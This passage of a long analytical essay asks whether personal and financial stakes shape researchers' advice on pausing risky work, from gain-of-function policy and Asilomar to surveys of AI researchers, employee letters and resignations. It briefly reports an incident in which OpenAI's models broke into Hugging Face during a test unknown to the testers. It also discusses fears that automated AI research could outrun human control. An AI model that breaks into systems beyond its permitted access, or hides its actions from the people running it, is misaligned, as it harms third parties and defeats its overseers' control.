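The argument revived in 2014 after several accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. That July, the Cambridge Working Group, made up of scientists and other experts, asked researchers to curtail experiments that could create pandemic pathogens until somebody had credibly assessed the risks and benefits. They suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point. Another group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely and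 that this work was necessary to understand and treat disease. Its founders were mostly virologists and other microbiologists.

In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began to review proposals case by case.

### The funding ban of 2026

COVID-19 made the dispute much more bitter, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. In 2023 a group of working virologists published *Virology under the Microscope*, which blamed "a small but vocal group" for confusing legitimate questions about safety with uncertainty about the origin of the pandemic. They offered their expertise to policymakers and defended the existing oversight. The Biden administration still announced tighter rules in 2024. Reason (2025) reports that the next administration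 suspended them before they took effect.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had written a stricter policy, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). Two days later NIH stopped considering new grants for it. The government later suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and that doctors can treat it.

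The permanent policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026), bans federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or helping it resist treatment, if serious harm to society could follow. A single independent body must review borderline projects, and the government must publish the names of the body's members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The policy doesn't define a conflict of interest. Most virologists could serve if the term covers only people whose own projects are under review, but very few could if it covers anyone whose field depends on the outcome.

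Scientists still have to be the first to recognise dangerous work. Before applying for money, the lead researcher must state in writing whether a project falls under the ban. The review body may check up to a quarter of the statements that a project falls outside the ban, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for five years. The suspensions of 2025 remain in force until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the new reviews. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the date for implementing the policy.

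In its *ASM Statement on USG High-Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), the American Society for Microbiology supported robust oversight but said that the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who helped lead the Cambridge Working Group, also criticized the policy. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply it in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism is more persuasive than the society's because he had spent years asking for stricter controls.

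### Did position track personal stake?

In 1974, scientists' positions on halting recombinant DNA experiments mostly did not follow their own interests. Those who called for the halt included the inventors of the technique, who had more to lose than almost anyone. Scientists' positions matched their interests more closely once the debate turned to legislation.

The two sides in the pathogen dispute look much more like the specialists who favour their own treatments. Researchers who do the disputed experiments have generally defended them, and many of the critics study something else. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *Headwinds and harm*, describes "pushback from researchers" as the one constant since the controversy began. But he is a virologist, best known for his work on HIV, and he strongly opposes the experiments. Baruch Fischhoff, a decision scientist, co-wrote one of the articles he attacks,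 a defence of gain-of-function research.

Most of the microbiologists who object to restrictions wouldn't lose an experiment to a narrow ban. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop of scientists with varied opinions, which found that the disputed work makes up a very small fraction of biological research. The objectors may be defending colleagues or the standing of their field. They may also fear that a narrow ban would grow, and the suspended tuberculosis projects suggest that this fear is reasonable. The American Statistical Association, whose members don't usually handle viruses, also signed the letter that scientific societies sent to the government with concerns about the 2025 order (American Society for Microbiology, *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy*).

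There doesn't seem to be a survey in which virologists who do these experiments, other virologists and scientists in unrelated fields all answered the same questions. Such a survey would be better evidence than any of this. The lists of signatures can't replace it, because people with strong opinions are the most likely to sign.

### Did insiders know things that outsiders missed?

The molecular biologists were the first to notice that recombinant DNA might be dangerous, but they were less good at estimating the danger because few of them had studied how bacteria infect people. Specialists in infectious disease later supplied much of that knowledge. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, these specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic. The best-informed advisers on the danger therefore worked in a neighbouring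 field and had less to lose from a halt.

People with no scientific training also judged research better than many biologists had feared. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of local residents, none of whom worked in the field, to study it. After several months of hearings, the panel advised the city to let the research resume with a few extra precautions, which was close to what the scientists wanted.

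In the bird-flu case, the insiders had information that changed the decision. Early reports had suggested that Fouchier had made an extremely deadly virus that spread easily. He explained in 2012 that the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. Fouchier had an obvious interest in saying so, but the board could examine his data instead of relying on his word. His expertise was less useful for judging whether the experiment was worth the risk, because that also depended on how often laboratories have accidents and how far an escaped virus would spread. Epidemiologists like Lipsitch knew at least as much about both questions.

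### How did the advice look later?

Recombinant DNA has caused no known epidemic, and it has given patients human insulin and many other drugs. In hindsight, the scientists who signed the 1974 letter overestimated the danger of research they wanted to do, so their error went against their interests. Watson regretted the halt because the research turned out to be safe. But nobody had good data on the risk in 1974, and it was worth delaying the research a few months to find out more. The early precautions may also have prevented an accident.

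The organisers' decision to leave out weapons looks much worse. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme until the country collapsed, and its scientists used genetic engineering to make germs harder to treat. A discussion at Asilomar might not have changed that, but the organisers had left out the subject most likely to alarm the public, and it proved to be the more serious danger.

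It is too early to reach a comparable verdict on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The 2011 flu experiments did not start a pandemic, but a few years is too short a period to judge the risk of an accident that might happen once in a century. Wain-Hobson challenges defenders to name one case in which the most dangerous kind of experiment helped develop a test, drug or vaccine. Defenders answer that the research also helps scientists judge which natural viruses are threatening, a benefit that is much harder to count. The 2026 ban shows that the critics persuaded an administration, but it doesn't prove that they were right.

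Knowing the origin of COVID-19 would not settle the matter either, and virologists have an interest in that question too. In *Statement in Support of*, a letter backing the 2023 article, members of the Australasian Virology Society write that the evidence best supports natural transmission from animals, and they defend gain-of-function research. They may well be right about the origin, but that answer also does their field the least harm.

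### Why AI is a harder case

Most of the molecular biologists in 1974 worked at universities and relied on public grants. NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw funding, so the government did not need a new law. That method has never covered privately funded research well, and even the 2026 policy acknowledges that a complete ban would need action by Congress. AI companies pay for frontier training with investors' money and their own revenue, so no government agency can stop it by refusing a grant.

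The biologists also called for their halt before the industry existed. Boyer had no company shares when he signed the letter, and a two-year delay would have cost investors almost nothing because there were hardly any investors. Many AI engineers already hold shares worth millions in companies that have promised to spend hundreds of billions on computing. If AI researchers could ever have proposed a halt without threatening anyone's fortune, as the biologists could in July 1974, they no longer can.

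An AI pause could be easier to arrange than the one Berg's group sought. Berg's group had to persuade scientists in many countries, while an agreement among a handful of companies would cover most frontier AI development. But independent advice is harder to find in AI, because frontier companies keep many of their methods secret. Biologists published theirs, so a specialist in gut bacteria who had never spliced a gene could test whether the feared accident was likely. Outsiders who know enough about AI and have no stake in it often cannot run the equivalent test.

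## Do AI researchers in industry hold different views on regulation?

AI researchers have answered several surveys about restricting their research, and some surveys compare researchers at companies with researchers at universities. Those at companies trust the industry more and are more optimistic about AI's effects. It is much less clear that they are more opposed to restrictions, because hardly any of the published results on restrictions separate the two groups.

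### Trust in AI companies

The widest gap comes from a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, surveyed between 14 August and 31 October 2024. Pew emailed authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, and 12% responded. Of the respondents, 66% worked at a college or university and 21% for a private company. Students made up 40% of the sample.

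Pew asked how much confidence the experts had in American companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". Among university experts, 60% had little or none, compared with 39% of company experts. Only about 210 of the experts worked for companies, so chance could easily produce a seven-point gap between the groups, but not a 21-point gap.

To answer this question, company experts had to judge their own employers or very similar firms. They may have been too kind, though they may also know of precautions that outsiders never see. University experts have reasons to be harsh, since companies hire away their colleagues and students. Even so, two in five company experts had little confidence in companies, which is a large share given that the industry pays them.

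Pew Research Center (2025) also published several other answers by employer and by gender.

| Share of experts who... | University | Company | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life** | 45% | 54% | 53% | 30% |
| **expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years** | 55% | 63% | 63% | 36% |
| **expect AI to benefit them personally** | 75% | 80% | 81% | 64% |
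| **think AI's designers take women's views into account well** | 42% | 52% | 50% | 27% |

Company experts were more positive on every question, but by ten points at most, and the five-point gap on personal benefit could be due to chance. The gap between men and women was more than twice as large as the gap between the two sectors. If companies employ a higher share of men, some of the gap between sectors is due to gender.

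Gender can't fully explain the eight-point gap between the university and company groups on AI's effect on the country. That would require the share of women to be about 30 percentage points higher in the university group, which is hardly possible when women made up only 21% of the sample. Pew did not publish comparable figures for other differences between the sectors, such as which branch of AI people work in.

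### Too much regulation or too little?

Pew also asked whether the experts were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating the use of AI or not far enough. Of the experts, 56% worried more that it would not go far enough, compared with 58% of American adults. Pew's report does not break down the experts' answers by employer.

Even a very large split between university and company experts would leave many company experts worried that the government would do too little. If the gap were as wide as the one on trust in companies, and experts outside the two groups answered like the average expert, about 61% of university experts and 40% of company experts would have worried more about too little regulation than too much.

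McClain and colleagues report that experts in the two sectors had similarly low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, with 53% of all experts having little or none. If company experts are keener to avoid regulation, lower confidence in the government is probably not the reason.

The question also doesn't specify what the regulation would do. An expert who wants stricter rules on facial recognition and one who wants to halt the training of frontier models would both choose "not far enough". Facial recognition rules wouldn't affect the job of an engineer who trains frontier models, so her answer wouldn't show what she would tell a legislature about halting that training.

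### What researchers in firms worry about

A larger survey from University College London shows smaller differences between the sectors. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed nearly 100,000 people who had posted AI papers on a public archive, and analysed 4,260 responses from 20 June to 22 July 2024. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector. Respondents came from 92 countries, so American politics should affect the results less than it affects Pew's.

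Researchers in firms were more likely than other researchers to think the public worried too much about AI's dangers. Someone who believes this will probably have little sympathy for public demands to slow AI down. The belief serves the interests of people in firms, but it could also be correct, and they may have seen more of the public's mistakes about their products. Similar shares in each sector said that most people don't understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. University researchers evidently think as highly of their profession as company researchers do.

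The survey also included a question about training data, where a restriction would cost companies money. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text and images, much of it without asking the creators. When asked what the rule should be, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers said that companies should need the creator's explicit permission. O'Donovan and colleagues did not find a significant difference between the sectors.

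More than two in five industry researchers supported a permission rule, even though it would be expensive for many AI companies. This is some of the better evidence against explaining their views by self-interest alone. But the rule wouldn't abolish anyone's job, and many industry researchers work on products that don't use other people's work as training data. Academics also train models on such data, so they are not a neutral comparison group.

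The researchers also wrote down their biggest worry about AI. Those in firms named hype more often (7% against 4%) and jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%). Hype helps AI companies raise money, so staff who were only defending the industry would be unlikely to complain about it. But some may have meant exaggerated warnings as well as exaggerated promises, and people who think the dangers are mostly hype have little reason to want a pause.

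Across all sectors, two-thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for those systems' effects. Respondents risked nothing by agreeing, because the survey was anonymous, and the statement included nothing about fines or lawsuits.

### The danger and the speed of progress

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, including 2,778 in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. That result is now mainly of historical interest because AI systems have become far more capable since then.

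AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, and about 10% responded. It asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

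Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe may still oppose a pause because she thinks it would fail or help a less careful country catch up. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They suggested different remedies, and some explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem. An engineer who wants to keep her job can accept the danger and still find fault with every restriction, but a disinterested expert might find the same faults. Agreement about the danger is therefore a poor guide to the advice either would give.

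The wording of a question can also matter more than who answers it. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. These similar-sounding questions produced answers 56 years apart, probably a much larger gap than any between employers.

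O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts surveys partly for this reason. They say that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster), and that asking for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain researchers are. In their own survey, only about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry.

The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about fraud or misinformation, which she can already see happening. But the results show that comparing company researchers in one survey with academics in another would be a mistake. A fair comparison would ask both groups the same question at the same time.

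### A ban on AI that can feel

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked about outright bans, but only on AI systems with subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive the world and to feel things such as pleasure and pain. They told the AI researchers in advance only that the survey was about AI, which should have kept people with strong views on machine consciousness from volunteering in large numbers.

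Among the public, 66% agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately. The AI researchers were evenly divided, with 41% in favour and 40% against. The researchers were more likely than the public to disagree with a government ban (66% compared with 41%) and less likely to say that developers should never build these systems (17% compared with 41%).

The researchers were open to some regulation, with 78% rejecting the idea that governments should never regulate AI with subjective experience, compared with 70% of the public. Most also wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place now. They differed from the public mainly over bans and urgent regulation, the measures most likely to interrupt research.

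This is consistent with self-interest, but there is a more ordinary explanation. The median researcher put the chance that any AI system already had subjective experience at 1%, compared with 5% for the median member of the public. Someone who thinks AI with subjective experience almost certainly doesn't exist yet can reasonably see no hurry to regulate it.

The question is also narrow, since a person can oppose a ban on AI that feels pain and support a pause on training more powerful models, or the reverse. The main comparison is between researchers and the public, so it doesn't show whether company researchers opposed a ban more than academics did. Dreksler and colleagues recommend a separate survey of people who develop frontier systems.

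### What the gaps cannot show

Suppose a future survey found that company researchers were 20 points more opposed to a pause than academics. Their interests would explain the gap, but so would selection, if people who already opposed a pause were more likely to join companies. Company researchers might also have learned on the job that the dangers are smaller than they look from a university, or that a pause would be harder to enforce. Differences in gender, nationality or training could add a few points. A one-time survey couldn't show how much each of these causes contributed.

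Moreover, "industry" in these surveys mostly means companies outside frontier AI. Pew's list of conferences included one on AI in finance and another on language software in healthcare. A speaker at either might work for a bank or a hospital supplier, and a pause on frontier training would barely affect her work. If a tenth of Pew's company experts worked at frontier companies, that would be only about 20 people, too few to analyse separately.

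The AI Impacts survey has a similar problem. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts researchers think people at frontier companies were probably under-represented, because the survey took its names from conferences where those companies now publish less.

Most people who received these surveys didn't respond. Response rates in the four surveys from 2024 ranged from about 6% to 12%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting advanced AI, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of problem in 2023 and found that most of the groups they could identify responded at similar rates, but nobody knows whether the people who didn't respond held different opinions.

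These problems could hide a difference as easily as create one. For example, if engineers at frontier AI companies strongly oppose a pause and bank employees don't care, an average across "industry" will make the frontier engineers look more moderate than they are.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied nuclear missile guidance systems, gave a reason to expect differences within companies too. He argued that the people who build a technology are often uncertain about it because they have seen it fail. People one step away, who depend on the technology but hear about it from others, are more confident. People further away, or committed to a rival technology, are also uncertain. He called this pattern the certainty trough because a graph of uncertainty dips in the middle.

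If MacKenzie was right, an engineer who trains models at an AI company would be less sure that the models are safe than a colleague who builds products with them. The colleague sees the finished model and the test results, but not the failed training runs or the arguments about what the tests had missed. Investors and sales staff might be even more confident. A legislature that wants to hear about a model's weaknesses should then ask for the people who trained it, even though they would lose the most from a pause.

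O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie's certainty trough and conclude that their results support it, because there is more uncertainty among the researchers closest to AI. Their evidence is weak. They found that researchers' opinions varied widely, but people can disagree widely while each is quite sure of their own view. They also compared researchers by sector, not by how closely they work with the models. Researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much, which fits the trough only if most of them are a step away from building the technology. That may well be true.

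The trough could help researchers test for bias, because it and career interest predict opposite things. A pause would stop the work of an engineer who trains frontier models, so she has more reason to want the models to be safe than a product engineer at the same company who holds about as many shares. She should be more confident than the product engineer that the models are safe if wishful thinking dominates, and less confident if MacKenzie's pattern does. Even if she were less confident, she could still be biased, because she might have had more doubts without the job.

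### After the summer of 2026

The large surveys all date from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes may have changed considerably since the summer of 2026. In late July, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The researchers running the test had not known about the break-in. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. By September, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing down, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for slower development.

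These events gave researchers new evidence about the danger. They probably also made it easier for company staff to say they favour a slowdown, since their chief executives were saying something similar. If a survey now found more support for restrictions, it would be hard to determine how much of the increase came from each effect.

The surveys since then are small. Cybernews, an online technology publication, questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third thought it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI's long-term effects to be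 good. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points through chance alone.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same survey, with those who wanted to slow down and those who wanted to stop counted together, so treating it as a second piece of evidence would be unwise.

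Many company researchers also have far more money at stake than they did in 2024, especially at Anthropic. Even a perfect survey from that year would have measured researchers' opinions when they had less money at stake and less evidence of danger.

### A study that could settle the matter

The best way to find out whether a personal stake changes people's advice is to question the same people before and after that stake changes. Following engineers from before they apply for jobs would show how much of the difference in views comes from who enters industry. Separating the influence of money from that of the work itself requires events that change only one of them.

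An engineer who sells most of her shares but stays on the same team has less money at risk from a pause, but her work is just as exciting. If she then becomes more favourable to a pause, money was probably affecting her view. If she instead moves from a team that trains frontier models to one that builds products at the same company, she keeps her shares and most of her knowledge, but a pause would no longer end her daily work. A change of view after that move would be the most direct evidence yet that wanting to keep doing the work affects engineers' views on a pause.

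People who choose to sell their shares or move may already have changed their minds, so studies should look for changes that someone else imposed. In OpenAI's 2025 share sale, for example, staff could sell only shares they had held for at least two years. Employees just above and just below that limit probably had similar opinions beforehand, so a later difference between them would suggest that being able to sell had affected their views. Similarly, if a company cancelled a project and reassigned the whole team, a study could test whether attachment to the work had affected the team's views.

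An independent organisation would have to run the study and keep participants' names from their employers. It could question a few thousand engineers every six months about specific proposals, including a disclosure law, a one-year pause and a ban on superintelligence. It should also ask about a restriction in an unrelated field, to detect people who have become more favourable to regulation in general. Asking for technical predictions that can be checked later would help show whether someone's view had changed because they had learned something.

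Engineers whose jobs and shares stayed the same would form the comparison group. If another incident like the one at Hugging Face made both groups more worried, the organisers could subtract the common change.

A study of about 500 engineers could be large enough. Suppose they rate their support for a pause from 0 to 100, and their ratings typically shift by about 20 points between surveys for various reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of five points, the organisers would need about 250 people whose stake had changed and 250 whose stake had not. Frontier companies employ enough engineers for that, but many would hesitate to tell a stranger what they think of their employer's future, even with a strong promise of secrecy.

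A clear shift in people's views on regulation after they sold their shares or changed teams would be strong evidence of bias. Finding no shift would be weaker evidence against bias, because someone who has defended a view for five years may keep believing it long after she stops benefiting from it.

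## What do insiders' letters, resignations and silences show?

An engineer who answers an anonymous survey risks nothing. If she signs a public letter, she may annoy her managers, and if she resigns, she gives up her pay and perhaps some of her shares. When someone accepts a real loss to recommend a restriction, self-interest is a poor explanation of the advice. But AI company staff have lost very little by many of their public acts, and have won approval for some, so we should ask in each case what the person stood to lose.

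### The statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and there is no way to slow them all down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

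They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. A government could grant the request in full and spend years working out how to check that every company had slowed down, without ever ordering a slowdown.

On the first day 1,134 people signed the statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By early August the total was 1,324, according to Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

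OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the open letter, in responses reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI said AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools for doing so. Anthropic said its own research, published the month before, pointed to the same need. When Gold (2026) reported the story for CNN in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Meta had declined to comment and Google had not responded.

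### Who signed

That evening, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories into *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller companies.

Andrew Trask, an AI researcher whose figures thezvi quotes, used employee counts from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because he counted signatories from anywhere in Google but divided by DeepMind's staff alone. Across the three companies, about 4% had signed.

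The other 96% did not necessarily oppose the statement. It had been public for a day, and some employees may not have heard of it. thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, who signed at a much higher rate. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in signatures is also hard to interpret. Anthropic may attract people who worry more about AI, but its employees could see that their chief executive had signed.

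The signatories' job titles are of limited help. Many gave none, and many others called themselves a "member of technical staff", which can describe almost any technical job at these companies. Still, the signatories included more than safety researchers, who might gain influence from a slowdown. At least eight said they worked on pretraining, which a pause would most obviously stop. Recruiters and salespeople also signed, and they hold shares but have no special knowledge of how models behave.

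### Did signing go against their interests?

Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, added a comment to his signature saying that models were doing more of his team's work every month and that it seemed prudent to have the ability to slow down. His team would be among the first to stop if governments used that ability, so he appears to be arguing against his own interest.

But Joseph was asking only for the ability. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option to pause later. thezvi, who warmly supports the statement, admires the drafting for letting such people sign. The drafters asked for preparation instead of action, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and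 did not spell out the threat of extinction.

As a result, people with very different opinions could sign. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expects deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thinks it could do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than improvise in a crisis. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. A slowdown would interrupt Clyde's own work, so his comment is much closer to testimony against interest than his signature is. Only 70 of the 1,134 signatories left a public comment, and most of the rest gave no sign of whether they agreed more with Clyde or Sawyer.

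Many signatories were also agreeing with their employer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the statement's language. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reports that he did not sign it but told reporters that "we agree on a lot of the principles". In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic who signed in July hardly risked their careers, and at Anthropic it may even have felt awkward not to sign.

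The signatures from Google and Meta are therefore more informative, since neither company had endorsed the statement. On the first day, 253 people from the two companies signed. Even these signers had some protection, because senior managers at both companies had signed, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had recently called for an international body to set standards for new models.

People could sign without giving their names, and 267 did. A rough count from akrolsmir's copy suggests that about a third of Google's signatories were anonymous, compared with a little under a quarter of Anthropic's and about a sixth of OpenAI's. One would expect this pattern if people felt safer when their employer had publicly agreed with them. But Meta, like Google, had not agreed, and fewer than one in five of its signatories were anonymous, so the pattern may be a coincidence or reflect something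 particular to Google.

A few people took more of a risk, making comments that a communications department would be unlikely to write. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that the industry aims to build things smarter than humans and doesn't know how to control them, a combination she called "insane and suicidal".

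The statement is good evidence that concern about automated AI research is widespread inside the companies, including among the people who build the models. But it is weak evidence that their interests don't affect their advice about pauses, because signing did not make them choose between their interests and their opinions. Almost anyone who thought a slowdown might someday be necessary could sign and continue their work.

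### Daniel Kokotajlo and the exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo faced a much harder choice when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He had worked on governance there and resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to disparage the company and not to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although he has said that the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

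Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. In May 2024, after Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo could not have counted on this when he refused to sign, so his willingness to lose the equity is still strong evidence that he meant what he said. He has since become a well-known forecaster of AI progress, which is a kind of reward, but someone seeking fame could have found a safer way than risking most of his family's savings.

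His sacrifice makes his advice hard to dismiss as self-serving, but it doesn't show that he was right about OpenAI, because a person can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief.

The agreements also made the silence of those who did sign almost worthless as evidence. Some former OpenAI employees had promised not to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Before May 2024, outsiders had no way to know this, and might have concluded that most former employees had left satisfied because few of them criticised the company.

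### The letters of 2024

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about "a right to warn". They said employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable as long as governments had no effective oversight of them. The Hill quotes their complaint that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that might be failing to deal with them. They asked the companies to stop making agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

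Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, about twice the share in July 2026. They included all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, which was not the letter's main target, was the only current employee of any company to give his name. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI staff openly signed a statement that the company had helped word. By then signing had become safer and OpenAI had dropped its harshest terms, so the change probably doesn't mean that its staff had become braver.

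The right-to-warn letter is a better test of its signatories' courage than of their career interest. They risked angering their employers, but granting every request would not have stopped anyone's project.

That September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, to sign Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans, and let the state's attorney general sue if a model caused a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic had concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of the month.

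Current staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta who signed that letter supported a specific law against their employers' declared wishes. This is better evidence of independence than the 2026 statement, although it comes from about a tenth as many people, and the companies were much smaller then. Some of the signatories had already left and had less to fear. The bill also mostly threatened to add costs and legal risk, so an engineer who loved training models could have kept training them under it.

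Employees have opposed their companies in larger numbers on other subjects. In 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, hundreds of staff at the two companies signed a letter urging limits on military uses of AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to take on a Department of War arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. So the fear of contradicting an employer does not keep everyone quiet. But those limits would not stop anyone from building the next model. No comparable number of current employees has publicly demanded an immediate halt to their own work against their employer's wishes, which would be the clearest sign that the wish to keep working does not govern their advice. The absence of such a letter is equally consistent with bias and with most of them honestly thinking an immediate halt would be a mistake.

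### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon was one of more than 500 people from Anthropic on the July 2026 list. About six weeks later he resigned, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, and Anthropic was then two months from selling shares to the public. The amount he gave up is not public, but there were few more expensive times for an Anthropic employee to leave.

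His signature in July looked the same as those of colleagues who merely wanted the government to study the matter. Only his resignation showed how strongly he felt. Others on the list may feel as strongly but have not resigned, perhaps because they think they can do more good inside, or because they have children and a mortgage.

Resignations also give a lopsided picture of opinion within a company. An employee who becomes alarmed may leave and tell the newspapers, but one who becomes less worried usually stays, and journalists don't report her change of mind. If three alarmed employees publicly quit a company of 5,000, we still don't know whether worry was growing among the rest.

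### Political donations

Donations cost money and leave a public record, so they could add to this evidence. Candidates for the US Congress must report the occupation and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier AI safety, ran for Congress in 2026, and a political fund called Leading the Future spent heavily against him. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given that fund millions of dollars. His donations match his financial interests, but they are not evidence about the engineers who work for him.

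A count of engineers' own donations, by company and job, would be more useful. An engineer at OpenAI who gave to Bores would have backed a candidate her company's president was paying to defeat. But she might have given because of his views on housing, and $500 is little money to someone with millions in shares.

### Why people don't sign what they believe

In 2025, two campaigners circulated a short statement in favour of banning superintelligence to people who had done technical research on AI safety. Some of the researchers told the campaigners they agreed with it but would not sign.

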